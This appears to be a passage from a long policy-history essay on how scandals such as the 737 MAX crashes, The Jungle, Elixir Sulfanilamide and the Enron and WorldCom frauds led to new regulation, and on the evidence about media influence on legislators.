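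The act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings, which the MAX lacks. Two years after passing the act, Congress exempted two versions of the MAX that Boeing had not finished certifying, but in return required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. A single cockpit layout for all versions arguably helps pilots, but the exemption also spared Boeing an expensive redesign.

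Later reviews found that the new checks were weak in practice. In February 2024, more than three years after the act passed, an expert panel it had ordered reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety. Boeing had reorganised the supervision of its authorized representatives, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA's methods for finding and fixing Boeing's production problems were not effective. In March 2026 the department's deputy inspector general told Congress that the FAA still had too few inspectors to complete all its required inspections across the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026).

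The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. It renewed the company's authorization for three years from June 2025. That September it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some individual MAX planes, in alternate weeks. The FAA had issued those certificates itself since 2019.

The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and improved its compliance. The door plug blew out two days before that period ended. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024. The department then negotiated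 a new agreement worth $1.1 billion and asked the judge to dismiss the case. He did so in November 2025, and relatives of the victims challenged the decision in an appeals court. The only individual to stand trial, a former Boeing chief technical pilot, was acquitted in 2022.

### Pecora, Firestone and Kefauver

The Senate's inquiry into the 1929 stock market crash achieved little in its first months. In January 1933 it hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former prosecutor, who subpoenaed the banks' records and studied them before he questioned anyone. He showed that National City Bank's securities arm had sold Peruvian bonds to the public despite internal warnings that Peru was a bad risk. The bank's chairman, Charles Mitchell, admitted selling shares to his wife at a loss to avoid income tax, and resigned within days. Newspapers had reported the losses, but Pecora used the records to show what the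 bankers knew when they sold the bonds. Congress passed the Securities Act in May 1933 and created the SEC in June 1934.

In the Firestone case, several organisations each held part of the evidence. In February 2000, the Houston television station KHOU reported that Firestone tyres were coming apart on Ford Explorers. An insurance company had already sent the federal car-safety agency a list of similar failures, and Ford had been replacing tyres in Saudi Arabia since 1999 without telling the agency. Congressional hearings that September brought these facts together and showed that the law did not require companies to report safety campaigns abroad. An act signed on 1 November 2000, less than nine months after the broadcast, required companies to report these campaigns and to submit regular reports on deaths, injuries and warranty claims.

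From 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee used drug companies' figures to show mark-ups of more than 1,000% on some medicines, but by mid-1962 his colleagues had gutted his bill. Then in July the *Washington Post* reported how Frances Kelsey, an FDA scientist, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mainly in Europe. Within three months Congress passed a stronger bill, which required manufacturers to prove that drugs worked but left out Kefauver's main measures on prices. He had started with prices, but thalidomide was a safety problem, so it did less to help that part of the bill.

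### When reporters and officials work together

Kefauver's staff had tipped off the *Post* about Kelsey. Such cooperation is common, according to *The Journalism of Outrage*, a 1991 book by David Protess, Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues. They tested the usual account of how investigative reporting works, in which a story angers the public, who then force politicians to act.

The researchers arranged to learn about six investigations before publication so that they could survey the public and policymakers before and after each story appeared. For an NBC report on fraud in home health care, they asked some Chicago residents to watch the report and others to watch a different programme. Those who watched the report became more concerned about the issue.

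Across the six cases, however, public opinion did not reliably predict what officials did. Some stories barely changed people's attitudes but still led to reforms. These reforms often came from reporters and officials working together before publication. The NBC journalists, for example, had cooperated with Senate investigators, who had hearings ready to follow the broadcast.

Six cases, several of them from Chicago in the 1980s, cannot show how often this happens. The researchers also needed journalists willing to share their plans, and such journalists may be unusually well connected. The finding still suggests that a reporter who wants an investigation may do better to find out which committee has the power and staff to hold one than to wait for public anger. But officials have their own aims, and a reporter who depends on them may go easy on them.

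### Signs that a hearing is only for show

A hearing that looks like theatre can still be useful. The tobacco executives' sworn denials in 1994 were short, but they put the companies on record just before their internal papers came out. Several signs together suggest that a committee wants publicity more than evidence:

- It questions the chief executive before its staff have obtained and read the company's documents.
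- It calls no engineers, inspectors or other people who worked on the product.
- Members use their few minutes for speeches, and nobody follows up an evasive answer.
- The company misses deadlines for records without consequences.
- Members ask the company to promise improvements but set no date for checking them.
- Months later, the committee has published neither its evidence nor any findings that someone could turn into a bill.

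## Having a bill ready: The Jungle and the food and drug laws

Members of Congress had been introducing food bills since 1879, so when the public grew angry in 1905 and 1906, Congress already had a bill to vote on. After the 737 MAX crashes, by contrast, House investigators published their findings before the House took up a bill.

Theodore Roosevelt signed two laws on 30 June 1906. The Pure Food and Drugs Act came out of the long campaign and dealt mainly with labels. The Meat Inspection Act dealt with conditions in packing plants, and its supporters wrote it that spring, after *The Jungle* appeared.

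### Why the food bills kept failing

By 1900, factories made much of the food that Americans had once prepared at home, and buyers often couldn't tell what was in it. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes producers who stretched butter with margarine and lard with cottonseed oil. There was much better evidence that people who sold such food were cheating buyers than that they were poisoning them. Nearly every state passed a food law between 1880 and 1900, but only about half of these laws put a particular agency in charge. States also had little control over goods that arrived from elsewhere in sealed packages.

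The federal bills failed largely because each industry wanted a law that would hurt its competitors. In 1892 the Senate passed a bill that corn and hog farmers supported because it targeted lard mixed with cottonseed oil. Cottonseed oil producers stopped it in the House. Makers of two kinds of baking powder each called the other's product unhealthy, and by 1900 any wording of a bill would antagonise one side. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted to make the sellers of cheaper blends reveal their ingredients, and the blenders opposed this.

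Makers of patent medicines, heavily advertised remedies sold without a prescription, opposed any bill that covered their products. Many newspapers depended on their advertising and took their side. But large food companies often wanted a federal law to replace the differing state laws. The director of a Chicago wholesaler told senators that a company needed a lawyer in each state just to know the rules.

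### Harvey Wiley's campaign

Harvey Wiley ran the Bureau of Chemistry, the part of the Department of Agriculture that later became the FDA. The bureau began publishing studies of adulterated food in 1887. In the early 1900s Wiley fed preservatives to volunteers from the department's staff to see how their digestion was affected, and newspapers called the volunteers the "poison squad". He also spoke regularly to women's clubs, which became some of the most persistent supporters of a food and drug law.

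Wiley was not a neutral expert, since his bureau would enforce the law and gain powers from it. He also detested blended whiskey and worked with the straight-whiskey distillers against their rivals.

In October 1905 *Collier's* began a series on patent medicines by Samuel Hopkins Adams, who estimated that Americans would spend $75 million on them that year and swallow large amounts of alcohol and opiates. Wiley helped Adams research the series, and the bureau gave campaigners chemical analyses of the medicines. Congress received many petitions. In December Roosevelt asked for a food and drug law, and on 21 February 1906 the Senate passed a bill by 63 votes to 4.

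*The Jungle* came out as a book a few days after that vote. Law and Libecap suggest that Republican senators supported the bill partly because Roosevelt pressed them after the novel appeared, but the dates make this unlikely. The novel had been serialized earlier in a socialist weekly, but few Republican senators would have read it there. It could have helped the bill in the House, which did not pass it until 23 June.

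### The Meat Inspection Act

Upton Sinclair's novel follows a family of Lithuanian immigrants who come to work in Chicago. Only a small part of it is about the meat. Sinclair described potted chicken that contained no chicken, sour meat that workers rubbed with soda to remove the smell, and mouldy sausage that Europe had rejected and the packers sold at home. He had wanted readers to care about the workers, and he later complained that he had aimed at the public's heart and hit its stomach.

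The Jungle was fiction and Roosevelt distrusted Sinclair's politics, so the book's claims needed independent confirmation. Sinclair had also accused the Department of Agriculture's meat inspectors of negligence, so Roosevelt chose two investigators from outside the department: Charles Neill, the federal labour commissioner, and James Reynolds, a social reformer. They saw workers shovelling meat off filthy floors and found that many had nowhere to wash. They did not confirm the novel's most lurid claim, that men had fallen into vats and been sold as lard, but legislators could now rely on what two officials had seen in the plants.

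Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana drafted a meat inspection measure and attached it to the annual agriculture budget, which Congress had to pass anyway. The Senate approved it on 25 May. Roosevelt had kept the inspectors' report private and used the threat of publication to pressure the packers. When the House Agriculture Committee weakened the measure, he sent the report to Congress on 4 June, and the two sides reached a compromise within weeks.

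Beveridge could work quickly because an 1891 law had already created a federal inspection service, mainly for live animals and fresh carcasses. The 1906 act extended inspection to sausages and canned meat, set rules on cleanliness, and banned interstate trade in meat that had not passed inspection.

### What the large packers gained

Supporters of the 1891 law wanted opposite things from it. Cattlemen and local butchers hoped inspection would slow the sale of beef from Chicago, while the large Chicago packers wanted an official certificate that would help them sell abroad.

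The packers needed that certificate even more in 1906, when the scandal had frightened customers at home and overseas. They also won two concessions. Beveridge had wanted them to pay a fee for each animal inspected, but Congress gave the service $3 million a year from public funds instead. The final act also left out his proposal to require a date on canned meat.

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that big companies wanted the regulation of this period and largely got what they wanted. The large packers did favour inspection in principle, but they fought Beveridge's version hard and had not asked for a new law that spring. Like Philip Morris a century later, they seem to have bargained for good terms once a law looked likely. The act also put little burden on their smallest competitors, because slaughterhouses that sold only within one state stayed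 outside federal inspection.

### Three explanations for such laws

One explanation is that exposure informs voters. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that studying public policy is not worth most people's time, since a single vote hardly matters. Dyck, Moss and Zingales (2008), in *Media versus Special Interests*, argue that popular magazines can overcome this problem because their reporters gather the facts for everyone and turn them into stories people enjoy reading. Politicians who side with an industry then have more to fear at the next election.

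George Stigler, another economist, analysed regulation from the industry's side in 1971. He expected industries to obtain regulation that suits them, such as rules that keep out competitors, because a few companies with a great deal at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Kolko had already reached a similar view from the historical record.

Other scholars focus on people who already have a proposal. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop more or less separately, and that when they briefly come together, people with a prepared proposal can push it through. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) emphasises officials like Wiley, who had built a reputation and a network of allies long before the opportunity came.

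These explanations can all be partly true of the same law, and Law and Libecap found support for each in the 1906 food act. But each would leave different evidence. If exposure informs voters, legislators should vote differently afterwards, especially where more people read the story. If industry shapes the law, the terms should favour particular companies. If prepared officials matter most, the text should mostly predate the scandal.

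### Senators' votes on the food bill

Law and Libecap compared the Senate's February 1906 vote with a March 1903 vote on whether to take up a similar bill. They tested whether senators' votes were related to interests in their home states, such as the output of patent medicines or the kind of whiskey made there. They measured the strength of reform groups by the dues that residents paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol and supported the bill.

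In 1903, senators from states with large patent-medicine industries were less likely to support the bill, and reform groups had no clear effect. By 1906, the medicine makers' influence was no longer detectable. An increase of one standard deviation in temperance dues, a fairly typical difference between states, raised the estimated chance of a yes vote by about 15 percentage points in 1906, compared with 5 in 1903. In both years, senators from states that made straight whiskey were about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes than otherwise similar colleagues.

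This is roughly what we would expect if the *Collier's* articles had made it riskier for senators to side with the medicine makers, but the evidence is thin. Temperance dues had a statistically significant effect in 1906 and not in 1903, but the estimates are too imprecise for the difference between the two years to be significant. Law and Libecap also seem to have counted absent senators as opponents, since their data show 71% in favour even though only four senators voted against the bill.

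The result for whiskey is a reason not to give the magazines too much credit, because an industry that expected to gain from the bill was still helping to pass it after the exposure.

### Magazine readers and House votes

Dyck and colleagues collected 40 final House votes on domestic regulation between 1902 and 1917. Using a standard collection of investigative articles, they judged that magazines had exposed the subject of 23 of them. They asked whether members voted differently on those subjects, and whether the difference was larger where more people bought *McClure's*, a leading investigative magazine.

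It is hard to say which vote serves the public, so the researchers measured how far each member departed from their usual voting. Political scientists had already scored every member from left to right, based on their whole voting career. For each bill, Dyck and colleagues gave a member the average score of everyone who had voted the same way. A conservative who joined mostly left-wing colleagues on one bill would get a score further to the left for that vote.

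On exposed subjects, members moved to the left by an average of 0.023 points. The shift was larger in districts with more *McClure's* readers, by about 0.026 points for each standard deviation in sales, or roughly 1,200 copies. The paper describes these effects as 73% and 79% of the average score, but those percentages are large because left and right nearly cancelled out, leaving an average of only 0.032. The scores for individual votes ran from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a typical shift was around 2% of the range. The method probably understates the movement somewhat, as the researchers point out, because members who switch sides pull the average of their new side towards their own position.

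A more serious problem, which Dyck and colleagues acknowledge, is that people who already cared about monopolies or unsafe food may have been more likely both to buy *McClure's* and to elect members who voted for regulation. The House data cannot separate this from an effect of the articles. The sales figures are also from 1917, after almost all the votes. Seven of the 23 exposed subjects were tariffs, where magazine articles were only one of many influences on a member's vote.

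### Senators and *The Treason of the Senate*

To get around this problem, Dyck and colleagues studied a single series, "The Treason of the Senate", which *Cosmopolitan* published in 1906. In it, David Graham Phillips accused 21 named senators of serving business interests. On later regulatory bills, those senators moved to the left by 0.09 to 0.10 points compared with their colleagues, about four times the average shift in the House. However, they did not move further in states where *Cosmopolitan* sold more copies. That fits poorly with the idea that informed voters pressured them, though public shame may have been enough to change their votes.

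The better test is how the Senate voted on direct election of senators. State legislatures still chose senators, and critics said this let companies pick friendly candidates. The Senate rejected a constitutional amendment for direct election in 1902 and approved essentially the same one in 1911. Senators from states with more *Cosmopolitan* readers were more likely to vote yes in 1911, but not in 1902, before the series ran. A one-standard-deviation increase in circulation, about five copies per thousand people, raised the chance that a Senate seat switched from no to yes by 14 percentage points. Among the 20 senators who voted both times, the figure was 31 points.

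Comparing the same state before and after the series rules out explanations based on anything about the state that stayed constant. The result also held when the researchers controlled for sales of *McClure's*, which had similar readers but did not publish the series. But the comparison covers only 20 senators, and the circulation figures date from 1915. Reform movements may also have grown faster between the two votes in states where people liked such magazines. Dyck and colleagues concede that other factors could explain the House results or the Senate results alone, but argue that only media influence explains both. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since a different factor could explain each.

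The magazines probably changed some votes, but neither study offers much evidence about where the bills came from. The House had already approved direct election of senators five times by 1902, so in that case too the exposure helped a proposal that already existed.

### The 1938 drug law and Elixir Sulfanilamide

The 1906 food act did least about patent medicines, the products that had caused the most anger. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not cover false claims that a medicine could cure a disease. Congress amended the act the next year but required the government to prove fraud, which was very difficult. According to Law and Libecap, the government never successfully regulated patent medicines under the act.

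In 1933 FDA officials, with help from three outside lawyers, wrote a bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law. David Cavers, one of the lawyers, later explained in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that the agency could not legally spend public money on lobbying Congress, but it could exhibit products that the old law allowed. *Part II* of the FDA's official history lists some of the products in the exhibit, including a worthless diabetes cure, a radium tonic that slowly killed people and an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman. A reporter called the exhibit the "American Chamber of Horrors".

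Few people heard about the bill itself. Cavers found that the *New York Times* had run only one front-page story about it in five years, on a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He blamed the lack of coverage on publishers' fear of losing advertising. Meanwhile the industries kept winning changes to the bill. In 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA police even advertisements that affected health.

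In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance but did not test its safety. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* (Akst, 2013) counts 105 deaths, 34 of them children. Most of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining bottles. They could legally seize them only because Massengill had called the product an "elixir" instead of a "solution", and the name "elixir" was reserved for medicines containing alcohol, which this one lacked.

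### How the FDA used the deaths

Both houses of Congress asked the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department included the FDA, to report on what had happened, so the FDA could supply the official account and recommend a remedy. The report included a photograph of a young girl who had died and a letter from her mother. It presented the deaths as avoidable and argued for a change in the law, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*.

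Daniel Carpenter, who wrote *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* with Gisela Sin, thinks this kind of work by officials explains more than the tragedy itself does. By Asterisk's summary of his view, the FDA and its allies in Congress shaped the public story to their advantage. The deaths had received only limited news coverage, and the agency had already been seeking the power to approve drugs.

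Cavers's account fits the last point less well. He says the drafters of the 1933 bill chose to have the FDA keep acting only after a violation, and that Congress would not have accepted a licensing system. None of the earlier bills required approval before sale, and he thought the deaths might have happened even if one of them had passed. The two accounts are compatible if FDA officials wanted the power to require approval but did not think they could get it until 1937.

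After the deaths, Senator Royal Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman introduced bills on new drugs, and a House committee added a version of Chapman's to the stalled bill. The combined bill required a company to send the government evidence that a new drug was safe, along with its ingredients and details of how it was made. The company could normally start selling the drug after 60 days unless the government objected. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938, five years after Copeland introduced the first version and eight months after the first deaths. Unlike the 1906 food act, it let the FDA stop a product before anyone bought it.

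The deaths helped the rest of the bill much less. In March 1938 Congress left regulation of food and drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as the medicine makers preferred. In June the House approved a clause that would have let a single district court block an FDA rule nationwide. Apple growers had pushed for it because they feared limits on pesticide residues. The Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the old law than accept the new one with that clause, and negotiators from the two chambers softened the clause.

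### Timing, votes and content

Exposure explains the timing of these laws fairly well. Food bills had failed for 27 years, then one passed within nine months of the first *Collier's* article. The drug bill had been stuck for four years when the elixir reached the shops. The case that exposure also changed votes is weaker, though still plausible for 1906. It is harder to make for 1938, when so few people knew about the bill.

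Exposure explains much less about what the laws contained. The rules on food labels came from earlier bills and from disputes between industries. The meat disgusted Sinclair's readers, but they had no say in who paid for the inspectors. The requirement to test new drugs is the clearest exception, since it followed directly from the deaths. Even so, officials and legislators had to write the clause, and they already had an unfinished bill to put it in.

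An industry can help write a law and still fail to control the agency that enforces it. Law and Libecap report that Wiley enforced the food act in ways that helped straight-whiskey makers, but the favours did not continue after he left. His successors were mostly career officials with no close ties to those companies.

### Preparing a bill before the scandal

Campaigners who write a bill in advance must decide how much to ask for. Cavers admitted that the 1933 draft may have been too drastic, but he was certain that Congress would also have weakened the text that eventually passed if the drafters had started with it. Asking for somewhat more than the minimum therefore makes sense, provided the drafters know which clauses they can give up.

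They also have to decide when to show the text to the industry. In April 1933 the FDA's team met with food and drug companies but had no draft to show them, and the companies left suspicious. Cavers later thought it would have been better to wait a few months and circulate a finished draft. Circulating a draft gives opponents more time to organise, but it can also show the drafters which objections are easy to meet.

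Congress can pass a bill on its own or attach it to a budget that must pass, as it did with Beveridge's bill in 1906 and the aircraft certification law in 2020. Attaching it is faster, which matters because public attention fades, but it gives legislators less time to notice a bad clause.

One sign of trouble is a rival bill written by the industry's lawyers, since it lets legislators vote for reform without changing much. Another is an amendment that moves enforcement to an agency the industry prefers. Supporters can also hurt a bill by giving up too early. When Copeland introduced a milder version in 1934, the group Consumers' Research told its followers that he had emasculated the bill, and many liberals lost interest. Cavers thought they could have helped prevent the much worse changes that came later. The women's organisations were disappointed too, but they kept lobbying until the bill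 passed.

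## Requiring outside checks on company statements: Enron and WorldCom

American law has required listed companies to hire an outside auditor since the 1930s. In 2001, Enron and WorldCom both used Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. It approved both companies' figures, so Congress had to fix an existing check that had failed.

### What Enron hid

Enron traded natural gas, electricity and other commodities. It used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran several of them. Some partnerships promised to cover Enron's losses on its investments, which let Enron go on reporting profits. But these partnerships relied on Enron's own shares to pay, so their promises were worth least when Enron was in trouble.

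In March 2001 *Fortune* published "Is Enron Overpriced?" by Bethany McLean. A tip from James Chanos, an investor betting against Enron's shares, had led her to the company's public filings. She asked how Enron made its money and found that even analysts who recommended the shares could not explain it. She did not allege fraud, and the article had little immediate effect.

Sherron Watkins, who had once worked for Andersen, knew about the partnerships from inside Enron. In August she wrote to Kenneth Lay that she was "incredibly nervous that we will implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay passed her concerns to Enron's usual law firm, which had advised on some of the deals and agreed not to second-guess the accounting. The firm recommended no wider investigation. In November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by about $586 million since 1997.

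### What Cynthia Cooper's team found at WorldCom

WorldCom's fraud was simpler. The company paid other telephone companies to carry calls. These payments were an ordinary running cost, but staff recorded billions of dollars of them as investment in equipment, which made profits look higher.

Cynthia Cooper ran WorldCom's internal audit department, which began examining the company's equipment spending in May 2002. Gene Morse, one of her auditors, searched the accounting system, often at night to avoid attention, and found huge transfers with no supporting paperwork. When Scott Sullivan, the finance chief, asked Cooper to postpone the audit, she went to the head of the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts. She also told KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen as the outside auditor. WorldCom disclosed $3.8 billion of false entries on 25 June, and later investigations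 raised the total misstatement to about $11 billion.

Cooper, an employee, found what the outside auditor had missed. She worked partly under Sullivan, but she had access to the accounting system and could report to people above him.

### Why Arthur Andersen's audits failed

Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. From 1999 to 2001 it earned $7.8 million for auditing WorldCom's main accounts and about $50 million for consulting, tax and legal support. A partner who challenged a client's accounts risked losing all of that client's fees. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

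Consulting fees probably explain only part of Andersen's failures. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, reports that researchers have found little evidence that such fees make a client's accounts less reliable. Enron paid $25 million for its audit alone, and a company that can dismiss its auditor has power over it even if it buys no other services. Andersen also failed at basic tasks. When WorldCom refused to give it full access to the company's main accounting records, Andersen did not tell the audit committee.

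Nobody with much power was checking Andersen either. Coates and Srinivasan describe how, before 2002, auditors needed a state licence but otherwise largely policed themselves through a part-time board that the audit firms dominated.

### From a stalled bill to a signature

In April 2002 the House voted 334 to 90 for a bill that left the design of a new audit regulator mostly to the SEC. Senator Paul Sarbanes, a Democrat who chaired the Banking Committee, wanted a stronger regulator and a broader ban on consulting. Republicans on his committee proposed more than 100 amendments. Sarbanes won over Michael Enzi, the Senate's only accountant, by agreeing that up to two members of the new board could be accountants. The committee approved his bill 17 to 4 on 18 June.

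Even then the bill seemed likely to stall. Romano (2005) recounts in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* that the Senate's leader, Tom Daschle, hoped at best for a vote after the August recess. WorldCom made its announcement a week after the committee vote, and Daschle moved the bill up to July. Republicans who had resisted it now helped to limit debate. The Senate passed it unanimously on 15 July, six days before WorldCom filed for bankruptcy. Both chambers approved a final version on 25 July, and President Bush signed it as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

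### How the act checks a statement

Suppose a telephone company pays $100 million to use another company's lines for a year. The whole sum should reduce that year's profit. The finance chief instead has staff record it as equipment that will last ten years, so only $10 million counts against this year's profit, which is now $90 million too high. Under the act, the false entry has to get past five layers:

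1. **Executives certify the report.** The chief executive and finance chief must sign a statement that it contains no important falsehood or omission and that they have evaluated the company's controls. The finance chief would now be lying over a signature. The chief executive may know nothing about the entry, but has a strong reason to ask.
2. **Management assesses internal controls.** These are procedures for preventing errors and theft, such as requiring an invoice and an approved project for every equipment purchase. If staff test a sample of purchases and find large ones with no paperwork, management can't report that its controls are effective.
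3. **An independent auditor tests the controls.** This step is called attestation. The auditor picks its own sample, asks for the invoice and sees that the company rented lines and bought no equipment.
4. **A new board inspects the auditor.** The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets auditing standards and reviews selected audits afterwards. If the auditor accepted the finance chief's word without seeing an invoice, the board can criticise or fine the firm.
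5. **The SEC oversees the board.** It appoints the members, approves their rules and budget, and reviews their penalties. It can also sue the company and its executives itself.

The board's inspection comes too late to correct this year's profit, but it gives auditors a reason to be careful. *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (2025) says the board inspected more than 230 firms and reviewed over 900 audits in 2024, so most audits are not inspected in any one year. A finance chief who forges invoices might also get past the auditor. WorldCom's entries had no invoices to support them, so testing the largest ones would probably have caught them.

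The act also moved responsibility for hiring and paying the auditor from management to independent directors on the audit committee. An audit firm may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies it audits, and it must change the partner in charge of each audit every five years.

The act lets a company keep weak controls as long as it discloses the weakness, and some companies do. Coates and Srinivasan cite a study of 733 companies that disclosed serious weaknesses. It found that 59% had fixed them within a year, while 30% still reported the same problem after three years.

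### What it cost and what improved

The second and third layers, which come from section 404 of the act, caused most of the complaints. Fortune 1000 companies spent an average of $5.9 million on them in the first year. Surveys found that costs fell by 15% to 40% in the second year, and by another 25% or so after the audit board simplified its standard in 2007. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for attestation, about 30% of their audit bill.

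Small companies paid more in audit fees relative to their revenue than large ones. According to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley takes toll on smaller firms*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 per $100 of revenue. Companies worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents.

The economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above $75 million, which needed attestation in 2004, with companies just below that threshold, which did not. Attestation raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for the average company in his sample, which was worth around $135 million. Companies that needed attestation also reported their profits more cautiously. But when the SEC gave smaller companies more time to comply, their share prices rose, which suggests investors thought the costs outweighed the benefits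 for them.

The evidence of benefits is harder to interpret. The share of companies whose auditors found their controls ineffective fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. Controls may have improved, or auditors may have become more lenient. In one study that Coates and Srinivasan review, only about a third of companies that later corrected a serious error had reported a control weakness beforehand. Not every such error comes from weak controls, but many weaknesses clearly go unreported.

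Other results are more encouraging. Auditors detected 6% of known corporate frauds before the act and 24% afterwards, according to Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. In another study, about half of the 1,233 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies, and those that left had done worse work than those that stayed.

The act's effects are hard to measure, mainly because it applied to all large listed companies and left researchers no similar group to compare them with. Stock exchanges also tightened their rules at the same time, and investors had become warier. Coates and Srinivasan conclude that research cannot yet show whether the act's total benefits exceed its costs. Coates, who helped oversee the act as a senior SEC official in 2021, was more confident in his 2025 testimony, saying there was no serious debate that the board had improved auditing. Better auditing still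 did not prevent some major failures. The investment bank Bear Stearns, for example, received a clean audit report in January 2008 and collapsed in March.

### Whether Congress legislated in a panic

Romano describes the act as emergency legislation that Congress passed during a media frenzy. She argues that much of it consisted of old proposals that reformers attached to the scandal. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, had tried to restrict auditors' consulting in 2000 and failed because Congress sided with the accountants. Legislators also ignored research available in 2002 that suggested several of the act's rules would do little good.

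They also barely discussed some of those rules. Of the 53 senators who spoke on the bill, eight mentioned independent audit committees and six mentioned loans to executives, which the act banned. Nobody raised either subject when the House debated its own bill in April. Romano favored letting companies opt out of such rules and adding safeguards to laws passed in an emergency.

Her criticism covers executive certification and the consulting ban, but not the audit board. Twenty-one senators discussed the board, and the House debated it more than any other subject in April, two months before WorldCom's disclosure. The crisis is therefore a better explanation for how quickly Congress voted on the board than for where the idea came from.

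Later studies have not supported several of the critics' predictions. Some critics expected the act to transform company law, which in the United States comes mainly from the states. Coates and Srinivasan found that only 15 of 1,293 Delaware court decisions on company law between 2002 and 2012 mentioned the act, and none held directors liable under it. Shareholder lawsuits rose for two years and then fell back.

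The review largely supports Romano on the consulting ban, but the two sides use different measures to judge audit committees. *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005), a shorter version of her article, reports that no study had linked independent committees to better company performance. Coates and Srinivasan cite evidence that companies with independent committees tend to have more accurate accounts. Accuracy is the better test because ensuring it is the committee's job, but companies that choose independent directors may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain the more accurate accounts.

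Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that Congress did not vet the act in the usual way, but thinks the act improved how companies are run. The 2007 revision may be the strongest answer to Romano. Congress had left the detailed auditing standards to the board, a sensible precaution for any bill written in a hurry, so the board could correct an expensive mistake without a new law.

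### Exemptions for smaller companies

The SEC repeatedly postponed attestation for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. In 2012, Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020, the SEC also exempted companies with under $100 million in revenue and less than $700 million in publicly held shares. All of these companies must still assess their own controls.

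In 2011, SEC staff studied companies with $75 million to $250 million of public shares and found no specific evidence that the savings from going further would justify the loss of investor protection (quoted in Claims Journal, 2011).

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, when companies in its small sample lost their exemption from attestation. It also found that in an average year from 2014 to 2016, 4% of newly listed exempt companies corrected a serious error, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that needed attestation and 2.5% of other exempt companies. Attestation therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, and new companies may make more mistakes.

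Supporters of exemptions say that compliance costs discourage companies from listing. Coates replies that a record number went public in 2021, long after the act took effect. Most newly listed companies were exempt from attestation by then, which weakens his reply. But the long decline in listings began before the act, and exempting small companies did not reverse it.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring attestation only from companies with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares for two years running, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026) adds that every newly listed company would be exempt for five years. In a letter to the SEC, the law professor Georgiev (2026) objected that about 81% of the domestic companies the agency analysed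 would be exempt by default, which would turn an exception for small and new companies into the rule.

Another proposal, from the New York Stock Exchange, would give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit department, as Cohn (2026) reports in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*. Cooper's internal audit department uncovered the fraud at WorldCom.

### Attempts to abolish the audit board

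President Trump's first administration proposed moving the board's work into the SEC by 2022. According to Accounting Today's *White House proposes folding PCAOB into SEC by 2022*, the administration wanted to remove overlapping powers and tighten control over the board's fees. Congress did not act on the proposal.

The 2025 attempt came much closer. A House committee voted 30 to 22 along party lines to abolish the board, according to CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025), and the House narrowly passed the measure in May as part of a tax and spending bill. The Senate's draft would also have stopped the SEC from raising fees to pay for its extra work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees* (2025). The board survived because of a procedural ruling by the Senate official who decides what a budget bill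 may contain, according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*.

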